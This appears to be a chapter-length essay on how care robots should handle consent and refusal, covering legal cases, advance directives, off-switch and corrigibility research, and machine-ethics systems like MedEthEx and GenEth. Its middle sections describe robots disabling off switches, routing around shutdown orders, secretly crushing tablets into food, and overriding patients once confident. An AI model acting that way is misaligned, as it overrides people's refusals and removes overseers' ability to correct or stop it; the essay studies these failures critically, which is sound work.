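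The robot's questions can themselves be a burden. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* warns that when a language model is part of a consent discussion, patients must also decide whether and how to deal with it. A tired patient may click through its questions as people click through a website's terms and conditions. If Annie says "yes, yes, I understand" to get rid of the robot, her answer doesn't show whether she has the capacity to decide.

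A more modest job for the robot would be to notice reasons to doubt a person's capacity and report them. *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world* describes a draft code of practice for the English Act that separates "considering" someone's capacity from "assessing" it, so that staff can raise a question without abandoning the presumption that the person can decide. A robot could do the considering: it might report that Annie gave three different accounts of her illness this morning, and leave the tablets in the packet until a nurse came. If the doubt proved unfounded, the nurse would have made an unnecessary visit.

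### Five kinds of consent

An unconscious patient can't be assessed by asking her anything, and many people a robot meets will simply not have said what they want. Sarathy and colleagues sort consent into several kinds, using the law of torts, which deals with wrongs that people can sue over. The kinds differ mainly in how much they depend on what the person actually wants:

| Kind | What the person wants | Example with a robot |
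|---|---|---|
| Actual | She is willing | A diner holds out her glass and a robot waiter takes it to fill it |
| Apparent | She is not willing, but the robot reasonably believes she is | A robot nurse puts a blood-pressure cuff on a new patient who, unknown to it, hates being touched |
| Presumed | She has not agreed, but the robot reasonably believes she would if asked | A robot pushes someone out of the way of a car |
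| Constructive | She objects, but a reasonable person would agree | A traffic robot keeps a driver at the scene of an accident while she demands to leave |
| Reluctant | She goes along with it unhappily | A woman stares at the wall and says nothing while a robot washes her |

Sarathy and colleagues think that actual consent can stop an act from being wrong at all. Apparent consent only gives the robot an excuse. The patient who hates touch has still suffered something she did not agree to, and the robot loses its excuse once it knows about her aversion. This should matter to hospitals whose robots share their records, because if one robot has learned that she hates being touched, the next doesn't have that excuse either.

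Presumed consent suits emergencies. In an example from Sarathy and colleagues, a child runs into traffic after a ball, and a bystander pushes him clear but breaks his arm. The bystander is not liable, because he had no time to ask and had good reason to think the answer would have been yes. Presumed consent can also cover small, customary contacts, such as tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Because the person has said nothing, the law requires a justification as well as a guess about their wishes. Sarathy and colleagues raise the possibility of limiting a robot's use of presumed consent to a few specially designed behaviours.

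Neither condition holds if Annie is merely asleep and refused the tablets yesterday. The robot can ask her when she wakes, and it has no reason to think she would accept them today. Presumed consent is a prediction about one person, so once the robot knows Annie's views, it learns little from the fact that most patients want their medicine.

Constructive consent rests on what a reasonable person would agree to, so it requires no such prediction. It allows the traffic robot to hold the driver even while she loudly objects. Sarathy and colleagues say that the law confines it to minor acts that society can justify. But a reasonable person's agreement is not the driver's own. A reasonable person might well take Annie's tablets, so a robot that applied constructive consent broadly could force her to swallow them and record that she had consented.

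Defenders of constructive consent can say that the accident scene has to be kept clear, and that nobody could do this if every driver had a veto. That is a good argument for overriding the driver, but it rests on safety and police authority, and her imaginary consent adds nothing to it. A robot should record the act as an override, as Fogal and Schwan would want doctors to do with Hansel, so that somebody has to justify it. Sarathy and colleagues worry that presumed and constructive consent together "start tearing away at personal autonomy", and constructive consent does more damage because it applies when the person has already said no.

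The law might treat the silence of the woman being washed as apparent consent, but her reluctance is a reason for the robot to ask whether she wants it to stop or would rather wash herself.

Answers can also come with conditions or expire. Sarathy and colleagues describe a diner who puts a hand over his glass and says "not yet", and another who will accept more wine only if it is a particular Malbec. A robot that recorded both answers as refusals would fail to serve wine that the diners would have accepted.

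When the patient can't answer, hospitals often turn to relatives. *Patient Information and Consent for Care in the Intensive Care Unit* (Rigaud, Ecarnot and Quenot, 2023) explains that French law requires doctors to consult a representative or a family member before treating someone who can't express her wishes, unless the treatment is urgent. Patients may name a representative in advance, but few have done so by the time they arrive in intensive care. Relatives may be too distressed to take in what doctors tell them, and some put undue pressure on the patient. Rigaud and colleagues therefore think relatives should advise, not decide. A robot should be at least as cautious with a husband who assures it that his sleeping wife would want the injection.

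### A card refusing blood

In 1979, a car crash in Ontario killed Georgette Malette's husband and left her unconscious. A nurse found a signed card in her purse, written in French, that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood transfusions under any circumstances. The doctor on duty, David Shulman, knew about the card but judged that she would die without blood and gave her a transfusion. He continued after her daughter arrived and told him to stop. Malette recovered and sued him for battery. The trial judge awarded her 20,000 Canadian dollars, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990 in *Malette v. Shulman*.

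Ordinarily, a doctor like Shulman may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because the patient would presumably agree. The card was a defeater, a fact that cancels a rule that would otherwise apply. Once Shulman had read it, he could no longer presume that Malette would agree, and saving her life did not justify treating her anyway.

Shulman's side argued that he could not be sure the card expressed her wishes, since it had no date and no witness. She might have changed her mind since signing it, signed it under pressure from her church, or wanted blood once she knew that the alternative was death. The court replied that he had no evidence for any of these possibilities. If they alone were enough to set a card aside, no card would ever work, because the people who carry them are unconscious when the card is needed and can't confirm their wishes.

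The Mental Capacity Act now addresses the doubt by requiring an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment in England and Wales to be written, signed and witnessed, and to state that it applies even if life is at risk. Malette's card had no witness, so it would not bind doctors there today, although they would still have to consider it as evidence of her wishes. These requirements suit a robot, which can check for a signature more easily than it can judge sincerity. But some people who meant what they wrote will lose their protection because they did not know the rules.

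A robot would also need to find the card. If it could presume consent whenever it knew of no refusal, it could start a transfusion without looking in the patient's purse. A designer who allows a robot to presume consent should therefore require it to search for a refusal first, as thoroughly as the emergency allows.

### A tattoo that says "do not resuscitate"

In 2017, doctors in Miami reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that paramedics had brought in an unconscious 70-year-old man with "Do Not Resuscitate" tattooed on his chest. The word "Not" was underlined, and what seemed to be his signature was beneath the words. He had no identification and no relatives with him.

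The doctors at first decided not to follow the tattoo, on the principle of avoiding irreversible choices while uncertain. They gave him antibiotics and fluids and supported his breathing and blood pressure. Then they consulted the hospital's ethics advisers, who thought the tattoo probably expressed what he wanted and recommended following it. Social workers later found his official Florida order refusing resuscitation. His condition worsened, and he died without the doctors trying to revive him.

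An older case makes the caution seem more reasonable. In 2012, the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* described a 59-year-old man who had "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest but wanted doctors to revive him. He had got the tattoo years earlier after losing a poker bet. When staff suggested removing it, he declined because he didn't think anyone would take it seriously.

A robot with good text recognition would read both tattoos but still not know whether the words were a refusal, since people get tattoos for many reasons and can't easily remove them if they change their minds. Malette's card was much better evidence, because people carry such cards specifically to refuse treatment and can throw them away if they no longer agree with them.

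The Miami doctors' initial principle is sound only for gaining time. Treating the man kept both options open while social workers looked for his papers. If doctors applied the principle to every refusal, they would have to ignore Malette's card too, because death is always irreversible and there is always some doubt. Treatment isn't fully reversible either. Chest compressions can break ribs, and a patient whose heart starts again may wake with brain damage, in the condition he hoped to avoid. Once the robot or the hospital has found the official order, the doubt is resolved and it should stop treatment.

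### Old instructions and present wishes

Malette was unconscious, so she could not express a wish that conflicted with her card. A patient with dementia may have signed a refusal years ago and now want something different. The usual view is that the earlier directive takes over once the patient can no longer make such decisions. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenges this view. She argues that many people in the middle stage of Alzheimer's disease still value things, even though they are too confused to make their own treatment decisions. She thinks carers should help them get what they care about now, within reason, and give the earlier directive less weight.

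Suppose Annie wrote at 60 that she wanted no antibiotics if she ever developed dementia. At 80 she has it, but she enjoys the garden and asks every day when she can go out. A robot that followed her directive without considering her pleasure in the garden would let a chest infection kill her. Jaworska's argument supports giving her the antibiotics. The opposite argument is that Annie foresaw being confused but content, decided she did not want to live that way, and made that decision when she could still understand the question. People who care most about how a life goes as a whole tend to side with the directive. A robot should not choose between these arguments, and her family and doctors usually have time to do so.

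### Asking in advance to be overridden

While they are well, some people with bipolar disorder ask others to take them to hospital or treat them during a future episode of mania, even if they refuse at the time. This request is usually called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract. The second name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Dutch law gives self-binding directives legal force. In a British survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, about four in five favoured such directives, mostly because they knew from experience how their thinking changed when they were ill.

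These directives reverse Malette's situation, because the person asked for treatment in advance and now refuses it. Still, a similar reason can support following the earlier instruction in both cases. During a manic episode, a woman may be unable to weigh the consequences of emptying her savings account. If so, her refusal does not settle whether to treat her, and someone has to work out what she would want. Her own directive is far better evidence of that than a guess about what reasonable people would want.

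The directive has much less force if the person who gave it still has capacity. Suppose Annie tells her robot on Monday, "Make me take my tablets tomorrow, whatever I say." On Tuesday she is calm and clear-headed, and she refuses. People can withdraw consent at any time, so the robot should put the tablets away. It may remind her of what she said on Monday and ask what has changed. If Monday's instruction were binding, anyone could give up the right to refuse by making one firm decision, and a salesman or a domineering husband could push someone into making it.

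Some people with bipolar disorder want a directive to take effect earlier. They find that the best time to act is early in an episode, when they can still pass a capacity test but already recognise the pattern that ends in disaster. If the directive waits until they fail the test, they may already have lost their savings. But an earlier directive would override a refusal made with capacity, so accepting it means accepting that a person can bind her later self as she can bind herself to someone else by a promise. Supporters think this respects her autonomy over a longer period. Opponents answer that people can break most promises and take the consequences, but strangers would physically restrain her to enforce this one.

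A robot in her home could help with the least controversial part, which is noticing early signs of illness. The directive might list signs such as three nights without sleep or a sudden run of large purchases, and she could ask the robot to ring her sister and her psychiatrist when it notices them. They would still have to find out whether she was becoming ill or whether there was another explanation, such as a new baby.

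## Refusal as evidence and refusal as authority

A robot could have two different reasons for putting Annie's tablets away when she refuses them. One is that she is probably right. She knows how sick the last dose made her and how much she minds feeling sick, so her refusal is evidence that the tablets would be bad for her. The other is that the decision is hers, so her refusal settles the matter even if the robot thinks she is making a mistake.

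Usually both reasons lead the robot to do the same thing, and a designer might never notice which one a program relies on. The difference matters when the robot is confident that Annie is wrong. If it obeys her only because her refusal is evidence, it will stop obeying once it has enough contrary evidence.

### The off-switch game

Computer scientists formalized the idea of refusal as evidence while studying how to build a robot that lets people switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot would behave differently if it was trying to do what a person wanted but was unsure what that was.

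In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person. It does not know *U*, but it has an estimate of how likely each value is. It can do one of three things:

- **Act** without asking, which yields E[*U*], the average value of the action given those estimates.
- **Stop**, which yields 0.
- **Defer**, which means proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

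A perfectly rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Deferring to her yields E[max(*U*, 0)], the average when every bad outcome counts as 0. This is at least as much as the robot would get by acting without deferring (E[*U*]) or by not acting (0), and it is more than either if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative. Even a robot that is almost sure the action is good gains a little by deferring, because the person will stop it in the rare case where it is wrong.

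In Annie's case, the action is giving her the tablets, and *U* is their value to her, counting both the nausea and the benefit to her health. Her refusal is equivalent to pressing the off switch. It matters in this game only because she is more likely to refuse when the tablets are bad for her. Lightning could also stop the robot, but it would be just as likely to strike when the tablets were good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot gains nothing by leaving itself open to such random interruptions.

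### A patient who may be wrong

Few people are perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They prove that a robot has no reason to defer to someone who might choose wrongly if it is certain of *U*, the value of its action to that person. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a similar robot will obey an order to shut down, but one condition of the proof is that the person never gives the order needlessly.

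Annie is not a toddler, but she can make mistakes. An invented example shows how often she must be wrong before the robot overrides her. Suppose the treatment is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, because a few patients react badly to it. Treating her without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If she always judges correctly, deferring to her has an expected value of 9, because she accepts the treatment when it would help and refuses it when it would not.

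Now let *e* be the probability that she judges wrongly, whichever way the truth lies. Deferring then yields:

0.9(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1*e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*

This falls below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Above that error rate, the robot does better by its own objective if it treats her regardless of what she says.

Working out what the robot should believe after she has refused gives the same answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the treatment would have helped her is then:

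0.9*e* / (0.9*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*))

| How often she is wrong (*e*) | Value of deferring | Chance the treatment is good, after she refuses | Value of treating her anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0% | −20 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 50% | −5 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 69% | about +0.8 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 90% | +7 |

If Annie is wrong one time in ten, her refusal reduces the robot's confidence that the treatment would help from 90% to 50%, and the robot stops. If she is wrong one time in five, its confidence falls only to 69%, and it uses force. If she is wrong half the time, her refusal provides no evidence, and its confidence stays at 90%.

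When *e* is 20%, the robot treats Annie whether she says yes or no, so it has no reason to ask her. A designer could still make it ask politely every time, and her relatives might mistake the question for a request for consent.

The limit of 18% also depends on how ill she is. If a successful treatment were worth +100 instead of +10, the robot would override her once she was wrong about 2% of the time. Her refusal would protect her least when she is most seriously ill, as it did when the robot counted lost autonomy as one harm among others.

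Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model of human error that would avoid this result. People in the model make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, so if Annie refused a life-saving treatment, the robot would take her refusal as strong evidence that something was wrong with the treatment. Some patients probably are more careful with important decisions, but they are also likely to be in more pain and more afraid, and the model doesn't protect people whose judgement gets worse under pressure.

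The robot may tolerate even less error in a person's answers when a mistake would do little harm. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives the example of Rob, an assistant that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking an Alice who never errs yields 40.5. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob books the room without asking. Rob is 90% sure that she will like the hotel, as sure as the robot was about Annie's treatment, but a bad booking would harm Alice much less than a bad treatment would harm Annie.

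An answer can mislead a robot for reasons other than poor judgement. Neth points out that the assistant might mishear Alice, or that she might be lying, even to herself. Designers could try to stop a robot from considering these possibilities, but it would then misunderstand people in many other situations. They also can't solve the problem by making the robot constantly doubt itself, because it would be of little use if it had no idea what anyone wants.

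### Erring on the side of obedience

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders and learns from them what its owner wants. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the owner is perfectly rational. Otherwise it can serve her better by working out what she really wants and sometimes disobeying her. The worse her decisions are, the more she eventually gains from this, but the longer the robot takes to learn what she wants.

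These proofs assume that the robot knows what sorts of things people care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some of the owner's concerns out of the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant concerns did much less damage. The robot became more obedient and still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

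The same omission could easily happen with Annie. Suppose the tablets make her drowsy, and she refuses them because she wants to be awake when her grandson visits. If the robot's model of her includes only health and pain, her refusal looks like a mistake. Worse, if nothing in the model could make refusing the better choice, the robot will ignore her the first time she refuses. If she keeps refusing, it may conclude that her judgement is very poor.

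Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to notice that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first few orders even if it disagrees with them, and checks how many its model can explain. If the model fails to explain many of them, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, checking ten orders was enough to help a robot with an incomplete model, and a robot with a complete model did as well as before. They conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

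Annie's numbers support that advice. Suppose she is wrong 20% of the time, which makes the robot just confident enough to override her. If the robot is right that the treatment helps 90% of patients like her, overriding them yields 7 and obeying them yields 6.8. But if the treatment helps only 70% of them, overriding yields 1 and obeying yields 4.4. Mistakenly overriding therefore loses 3.4, which is 17 times the 0.2 lost by mistakenly obeying. Obeying is the better policy if the chance that the robot is this overconfident is more than about 6%.

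A robot has more difficulty correcting an error in its own values. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines that one robot in ten has a programming error that makes it value a harmful result. The faulty robot doesn't know about the error, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. The harm occurs in one case in twenty, and the person loses 50 points each time, so she is worse off on average whatever orders she gives. If the designer programs the robot to shut down when told, the person can end up 0.9 points better off on average.

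Even this rule fails if the robot can avoid hearing the order. Carey shows that a faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can press the button if it expects to gain from doing so. A care robot that had to obey every spoken refusal, but scored itself only on Annie's health, would have a similar reason to crush the tablets into her yoghurt before she could say anything.

### When the robot no longer needs to ask

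The robot in the off-switch game defers because the person knows something it doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that a robot that observes everything the person observes never needs to defer, even if she is perfectly rational.

They also show that asking every time can be a poor policy when each side knows something different. In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code is written for. The assistant can only ask whether to run the code, so she has to answer without knowing which version the code is for. Always asking gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new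 version, which could crash her computer.

A medical robot might know Annie's blood results while she knows how she feels, but it can usually tell her the results. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can share everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. So a robot with better information has a reason to explain it to her before it considers taking over, though their proof assumes she is rational.

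A robot could also learn about Annie without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that if it has other sources of information, it may do best to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to relying on a robot's uncertainty. If a robot watched Annie for years and learned everything about her preferences, it would have no further use for her refusals. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

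A defender of the evidence view could answer that such a robot would be harmless, because it would override Annie only when that was better for her. But a robot can be certain and wrong, as Carey's faulty robot is. And some people would object even if the robot was right, as Dax Cowart did after his doctors turned out to be right about his future. If a refusal is only evidence, he seems to have had no grounds for complaint except the pain.

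### Whose decision it is

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, compares two hospital patients to describe what Cowart's doctors left out. Both patients need surgery to insert a feeding tube. Bob understands the operation but doesn't think it is worth the risk. Carl is confused about where he is, believes in conspiracies involving his doctor and has never been able to make such decisions. He also insists that he does not want surgery. Suppose the person who decides for Carl considers everything and turns the surgery down because Carl objects so strongly. Then neither man has the operation, in each case because he does not want it.

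Groll thinks their wishes are nevertheless decisive for different reasons. He calls Carl's wish "substantially decisive", because it is one of the considerations about what is good for Carl and happens to outweigh the rest. Forcing the operation on him might, for instance, traumatise him more than the tube would help. He calls Bob's wish "structurally decisive", because it makes what is good for Bob irrelevant to whether the doctor may operate.

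In a variation on the case, Bob's doctor treats him as though he were Carl. She weighs his objection along with the other considerations, concludes that he is better off without the surgery, and tells him that she has decided not to operate because he does not want it. Bob could fairly reply, "It was not your decision to make!" She has done what he wanted because he wanted it, but she has still failed to respect him.

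A robot playing the off-switch game responds to Annie's refusal in much the same way. When she is wrong 10% of the time, it leaves her alone because treating her would be worth −5. If treating her were worth +0.8, the robot would hold her down to do it.

Counting lost autonomy as a harm would only make the robot more reluctant to override a refusal. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 for the use of force. The robot now stops when Annie is wrong 20% of the time, but if she is wrong half the time, treating her is still worth 4 and the robot goes ahead. This may be the right way to weigh Carl's wishes, because somebody else has to decide what is best for him. It is wrong for Bob, because his doctor would not have permission to operate whatever the sum came to.

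Groll explains the difference by comparing demands with expert statements. If you know that a claim is false, hearing an expert assert it gives you no reason to believe it. But a demand can give you a reason to act even when you know that nothing good will come of obeying. A refusal that is only evidence works like the expert's statement, so it gives less reason to stop as contrary evidence accumulates. Bob's refusal is a demand, so better survival figures don't weaken it, although the doctor may use them to try to change his mind.

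### Reasons that a refusal excludes

This account draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, traces the idea to Raz's 1975 book *Practical Reason and Norms*. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that Raz understood some obligations as ordinary reasons for doing something, protected by an exclusionary reason. On this account, Annie's refusal gives the robot a reason to leave the tablets in the packet and a further reason not to act on the good they would do her.

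Excluding a reason is different from outweighing it. When a judge excludes a confession because the police obtained it illegally, the jury doesn't hear it, even if it is true and would convince them. Similarly, the robot can still predict that the tablets would help Annie, but the designer leaves that benefit out when programming how the robot decides whether to use force. The robot's decision is then the same whether the benefit is 10 or 1,000.

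The tablets' benefit must still count as a good reason for the robot to explain them again, or to find out whether there is a medicine that would not make her drowsy. Her refusal excludes only reasons that concern her own good, so the robot must still consider the safety of other patients. Reasons that a protected reason does not exclude can also defeat it. In Heuer's example, an elderly relative's urgent need for help may defeat a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

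*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a partly similar structure for making machines accept correction. It proves that no single score for a machine to maximise can meet a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every situation of a certain type. It therefore gives the machine several scores in strict order, so that the safety scores limit what it may do before its task score counts at all. If obeying refusals came first in such an order, neither Annie's health nor the safety of the woman in the corridor could justify force, because the first item outranks everything else. An exclusionary reason, by contrast, can remove Annie's good from consideration and still let the woman's safety count.

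*Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that the idea that moral reasons can be excluded conflicts with an attractive account of moral motivation. A good nurse, one might think, should never stop being moved by a patient's suffering. The paper instead explains apparent cases of exclusion as cases where one reason outweighs or disables another. Annie's refusal might disable the robot's reason to treat her, just as a lender who cancels a debt removes the borrower's reason to repay it. Whether her refusal excludes the reason or disables it, the benefit to her can't justify force. But if her refusal only outweighs the benefit, a large enough benefit would outweigh her refusal.

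### What authority leaves unexplained

Letting a refusal settle a matter whatever the robot believes gives people a lot of power, so a designer has to say who has this power and over what. The evidence view avoids this problem. When the man in the corridor refuses to be held, he shows that he dislikes it, which the robot could have guessed, but he gives the robot no reason to think that the woman would be safe without its help. To reach the same result, the authority view needs a separate account of the limits of a person's authority. It also needs the idea of capacity to explain why Bob's refusal settles a matter that Carl's does not.

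A person's authority can also extend beyond their body. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud concerts. Her doctors have warned her that without earplugs she may lose her hearing within a year, and she has ignored them. If a household robot hid her keys on the night of a concert, it would be taking over a decision that seems to be hers, even without touching her.

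Philosophers disagree about which right this would infringe, so a designer who wants the robot to leave Fatima's keys alone can't simply take an agreed list of rights from philosophy. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* attributes to Groll the view that competent adults each have a right to be the only person who acts solely or mainly for their own good, and denies that people have that right.

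Groll had already found cases that authority does not explain well. In his 2012 paper, the owner of a large company, Eleanor, asks her employees about banning trans fats from the cafeteria. They all oppose the ban, but she introduces it anyway, purely for their good. Groll thinks this is wrong, though it is strange to say the employees have a right to decide the menu, since Eleanor could have made the same change to save money. Another owner, Zella, introduces the same ban after her employees ask for it. She also treats their wishes as one consideration among others, but seems to do nothing wrong. If the employees' wishes had authority in Eleanor's company, they should have it in Zella's too.

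Groll prefers to explain the wrong by Eleanor's attitude. She overrules her employees partly because she thinks capable adults are failing to use their judgement properly, whereas Zella does not think this. Groll is unsure whether this explanation should replace the appeal to authority or add to it. A robot may have no attitudes, but the number *e* plays a similar part in its calculation. At an error rate of 20%, the robot forces the treatment on Annie because it calculates that a capable woman has probably made a mistake. That is wrong on either explanation. Groll admits he has not explained why overruling someone is wrong when the person really is making a mistake, and calls this a hard question.

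One answer is that people do better overall if others don't second-guess their decisions about their own lives. A designer who accepted this could make the robot obey Annie without weighing each refusal, and justify that policy by its good results. Robots often misunderstand people now, so the danger of overconfidence is a strong reason to adopt the policy. But it would lose this justification if robots became reliably better than patients at judging what was good for the patients. Anyone who agrees with Cowart that freedom includes the right to make wrong choices would want the robot to keep obeying even then.

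A robot that accepts Annie's authority must still judge, under uncertainty, whether she refused, whether she understood what she was refusing and whether the matter was hers to decide. It should not use its confidence in the tablets to make these judgements. Otherwise, the tablets' benefit would influence the decision even though her refusal ruled it out as a reason for giving them to her. Suppose she mumbles something that could be "no" or "now". The robot should ask her to say it again. If it treated her words only as evidence, its belief that the tablets are good for her would give it a reason to lean towards "now".

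## Rules written for machines that meet a refusal

Programmers and philosophers have been writing rules for cases like Annie's since at least 2006. Some rules have the robot score a refusal and compare that score with those of other considerations. Others have it obey the refusal by default, with listed exceptions. AI companies now mostly describe what matters in plain language and leave the machine to judge.

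### MedEthEx and the refused treatment

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started from the moral theory of W. D. Ross. Ross thought people have several basic duties, such as doing good and not causing harm, and that these can conflict. He offered no formula for settling the conflicts and relied on the judgement of thoughtful people. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an advisory program for health workers that learns a formula from such judgements.

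The program deals with a patient who has turned down a recommended treatment. The health worker can accept the decision as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets three scores, for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). The program used the ethicists' answers to four of the 18 possible cases to find a principle that covers the rest. Under this principle, the worker should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or lose a large benefit.

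Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because he has an irrational fear of medicines. An invented scoring shows how the principle applies:

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Accepting the patient's refusal scores only +1 for autonomy because fear has distorted his decision, so the worker should try again. If he refused because of a lifelong religious belief, accepting would score +2, and the worker should accept his refusal even though he is just as likely to die. Trying again never scores below −1 for autonomy because talking to him again is only a minor violation. The Andersons left −2 out of this dilemma because they would not force treatment on a patient.

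The principle cannot be a weighted sum. Anderson and Anderson (2014) mention in *GenEth* that they have proved fixed weights can't capture how the duties interact, and we can see why from the numbers above. Ignoring benefits, let *h* be the weight on avoiding harm and *a* the weight on autonomy. If the slightest harm justifies challenging the frightened man, then *h* > 2*a*. If the greatest harm does not justify challenging the religious man, then 3*a* > 4*h*. Together these require 3*a* > 8*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive.

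In MedEthEx, a fully autonomous refusal prevails however large the harm is, as it should if refusals have authority. But somebody must first decide whether the refusal is fully autonomous and tell the program, and that decision is the hard part of judging capacity.

Workers who follow the principle may also end a conversation too early. Dax Cowart was competent, so they would have taken his refusal of hand surgery as final and never learned that better pain relief would change his mind. A rule that protects patients from force should still let staff ask what is wrong.

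### How long a robot should wait before telling a doctor

*ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) describes a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine, whereas the pair's earlier system advised staff. A doctor enters when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the lost benefit. The system adjusts its scores for harm and lost benefit as time passes, and uses them to decide when to remind the patient again and when to notify a human overseer.

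For example, suppose that missing Annie's tablets could cause harm of 2 on the scale after eight hours, and that the harm grows steadily. If the system notifies the doctor once the harm reaches 1, it will do so after four hours. It might never notify anyone about a missed vitamin pill if taking the pill does a little good and missing it does no harm.

The Andersons put a learned principle of this kind into a Nao, the same type of small humanoid robot that Briggs and Scheutz had walk towards the edge of a table. In Scientific American, they called it a first demonstration of a robot guided by an ethical principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a later version that ran both in simulation and on a real robot.

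The later robot chooses among six actions and scores each one on seven duties. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give the scores at one moment. On the three duties left out of this table, every action scores 0:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge its battery | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
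| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

At this point the robot reminds the patient, which is the only action that honours a commitment. It recalculates the scores when its perceptions change, such as when a patient ignores a warning.

Of the actions this robot can take, notifying an overseer harms a person's autonomy most. It scores −2, which went unused in the earlier program because only force would have warranted it. The scores therefore compare the actions on a particular robot's list and don't measure autonomy on a fixed scale. If an engineer gave the robot stronger arms and added "hold the patient still" to the list, the ethicists would have to extend the scale and teach the program new cases before its principle could guide the use of force.

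Robots that can notify somebody are already in people's homes. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people that looks like a desk lamp. It can keep track of a user's medicines without being told to and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

### A principle learned from six drives

GenEth is a more general program that builds a principle through dialogue with ethicists. Anderson and Anderson illustrate it with a car that can take control from its driver. Doing so overrides a driver who wants to keep driving.

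The program begins with a principle so loose that it ranks every action above every other, then tightens the principle until it gives no wrong answers about the cases the program has seen. In one case, the driver steers round an object into a clear lane, and the ethicists want the car to leave him alone. The two options differ only in respect for his autonomy, so the program learns that taking control needs a justification. In the next case, the driver drifts in and out of his lane for no visible reason, and the ethicists want the car to take over. The program adds a clause that permits taking over when that would keep the car in its lane.

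The principle learned from six cases has five clauses, and satisfying any one of them is enough to make an action preferable. Under one clause, the car should take control whenever doing so better prevents imminent harm to persons. This clause ignores both the driver's autonomy and who is in danger. One of the six cases has a pedestrian in the road. In another, the driver is alone and about to brake for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind. The program learned one duty from both, although only the pedestrian's case involves an innocent person outside the car. In a care robot, the same clause would justify overriding Annie as readily as the man in the corridor. The ethicists could fix this by scoring harm to the person refusing separately from harm to others, but the program would learn to use the distinction only if they also gave it two cases that differed in no other way.

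Clauses can also contradict each other in cases that the program hasn't seen. Suppose the driver leaves his lane to avoid a child. The lane clause favours taking control, which would keep the car in its lane, but the harm clause favours leaving the driver alone, which would save the child. The principle then ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases don't cover everything a car might meet, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

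To test the program GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medicine reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They chose the program's answer 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist, the figure falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The test was also fairly easy, because 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the program. Still, on every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

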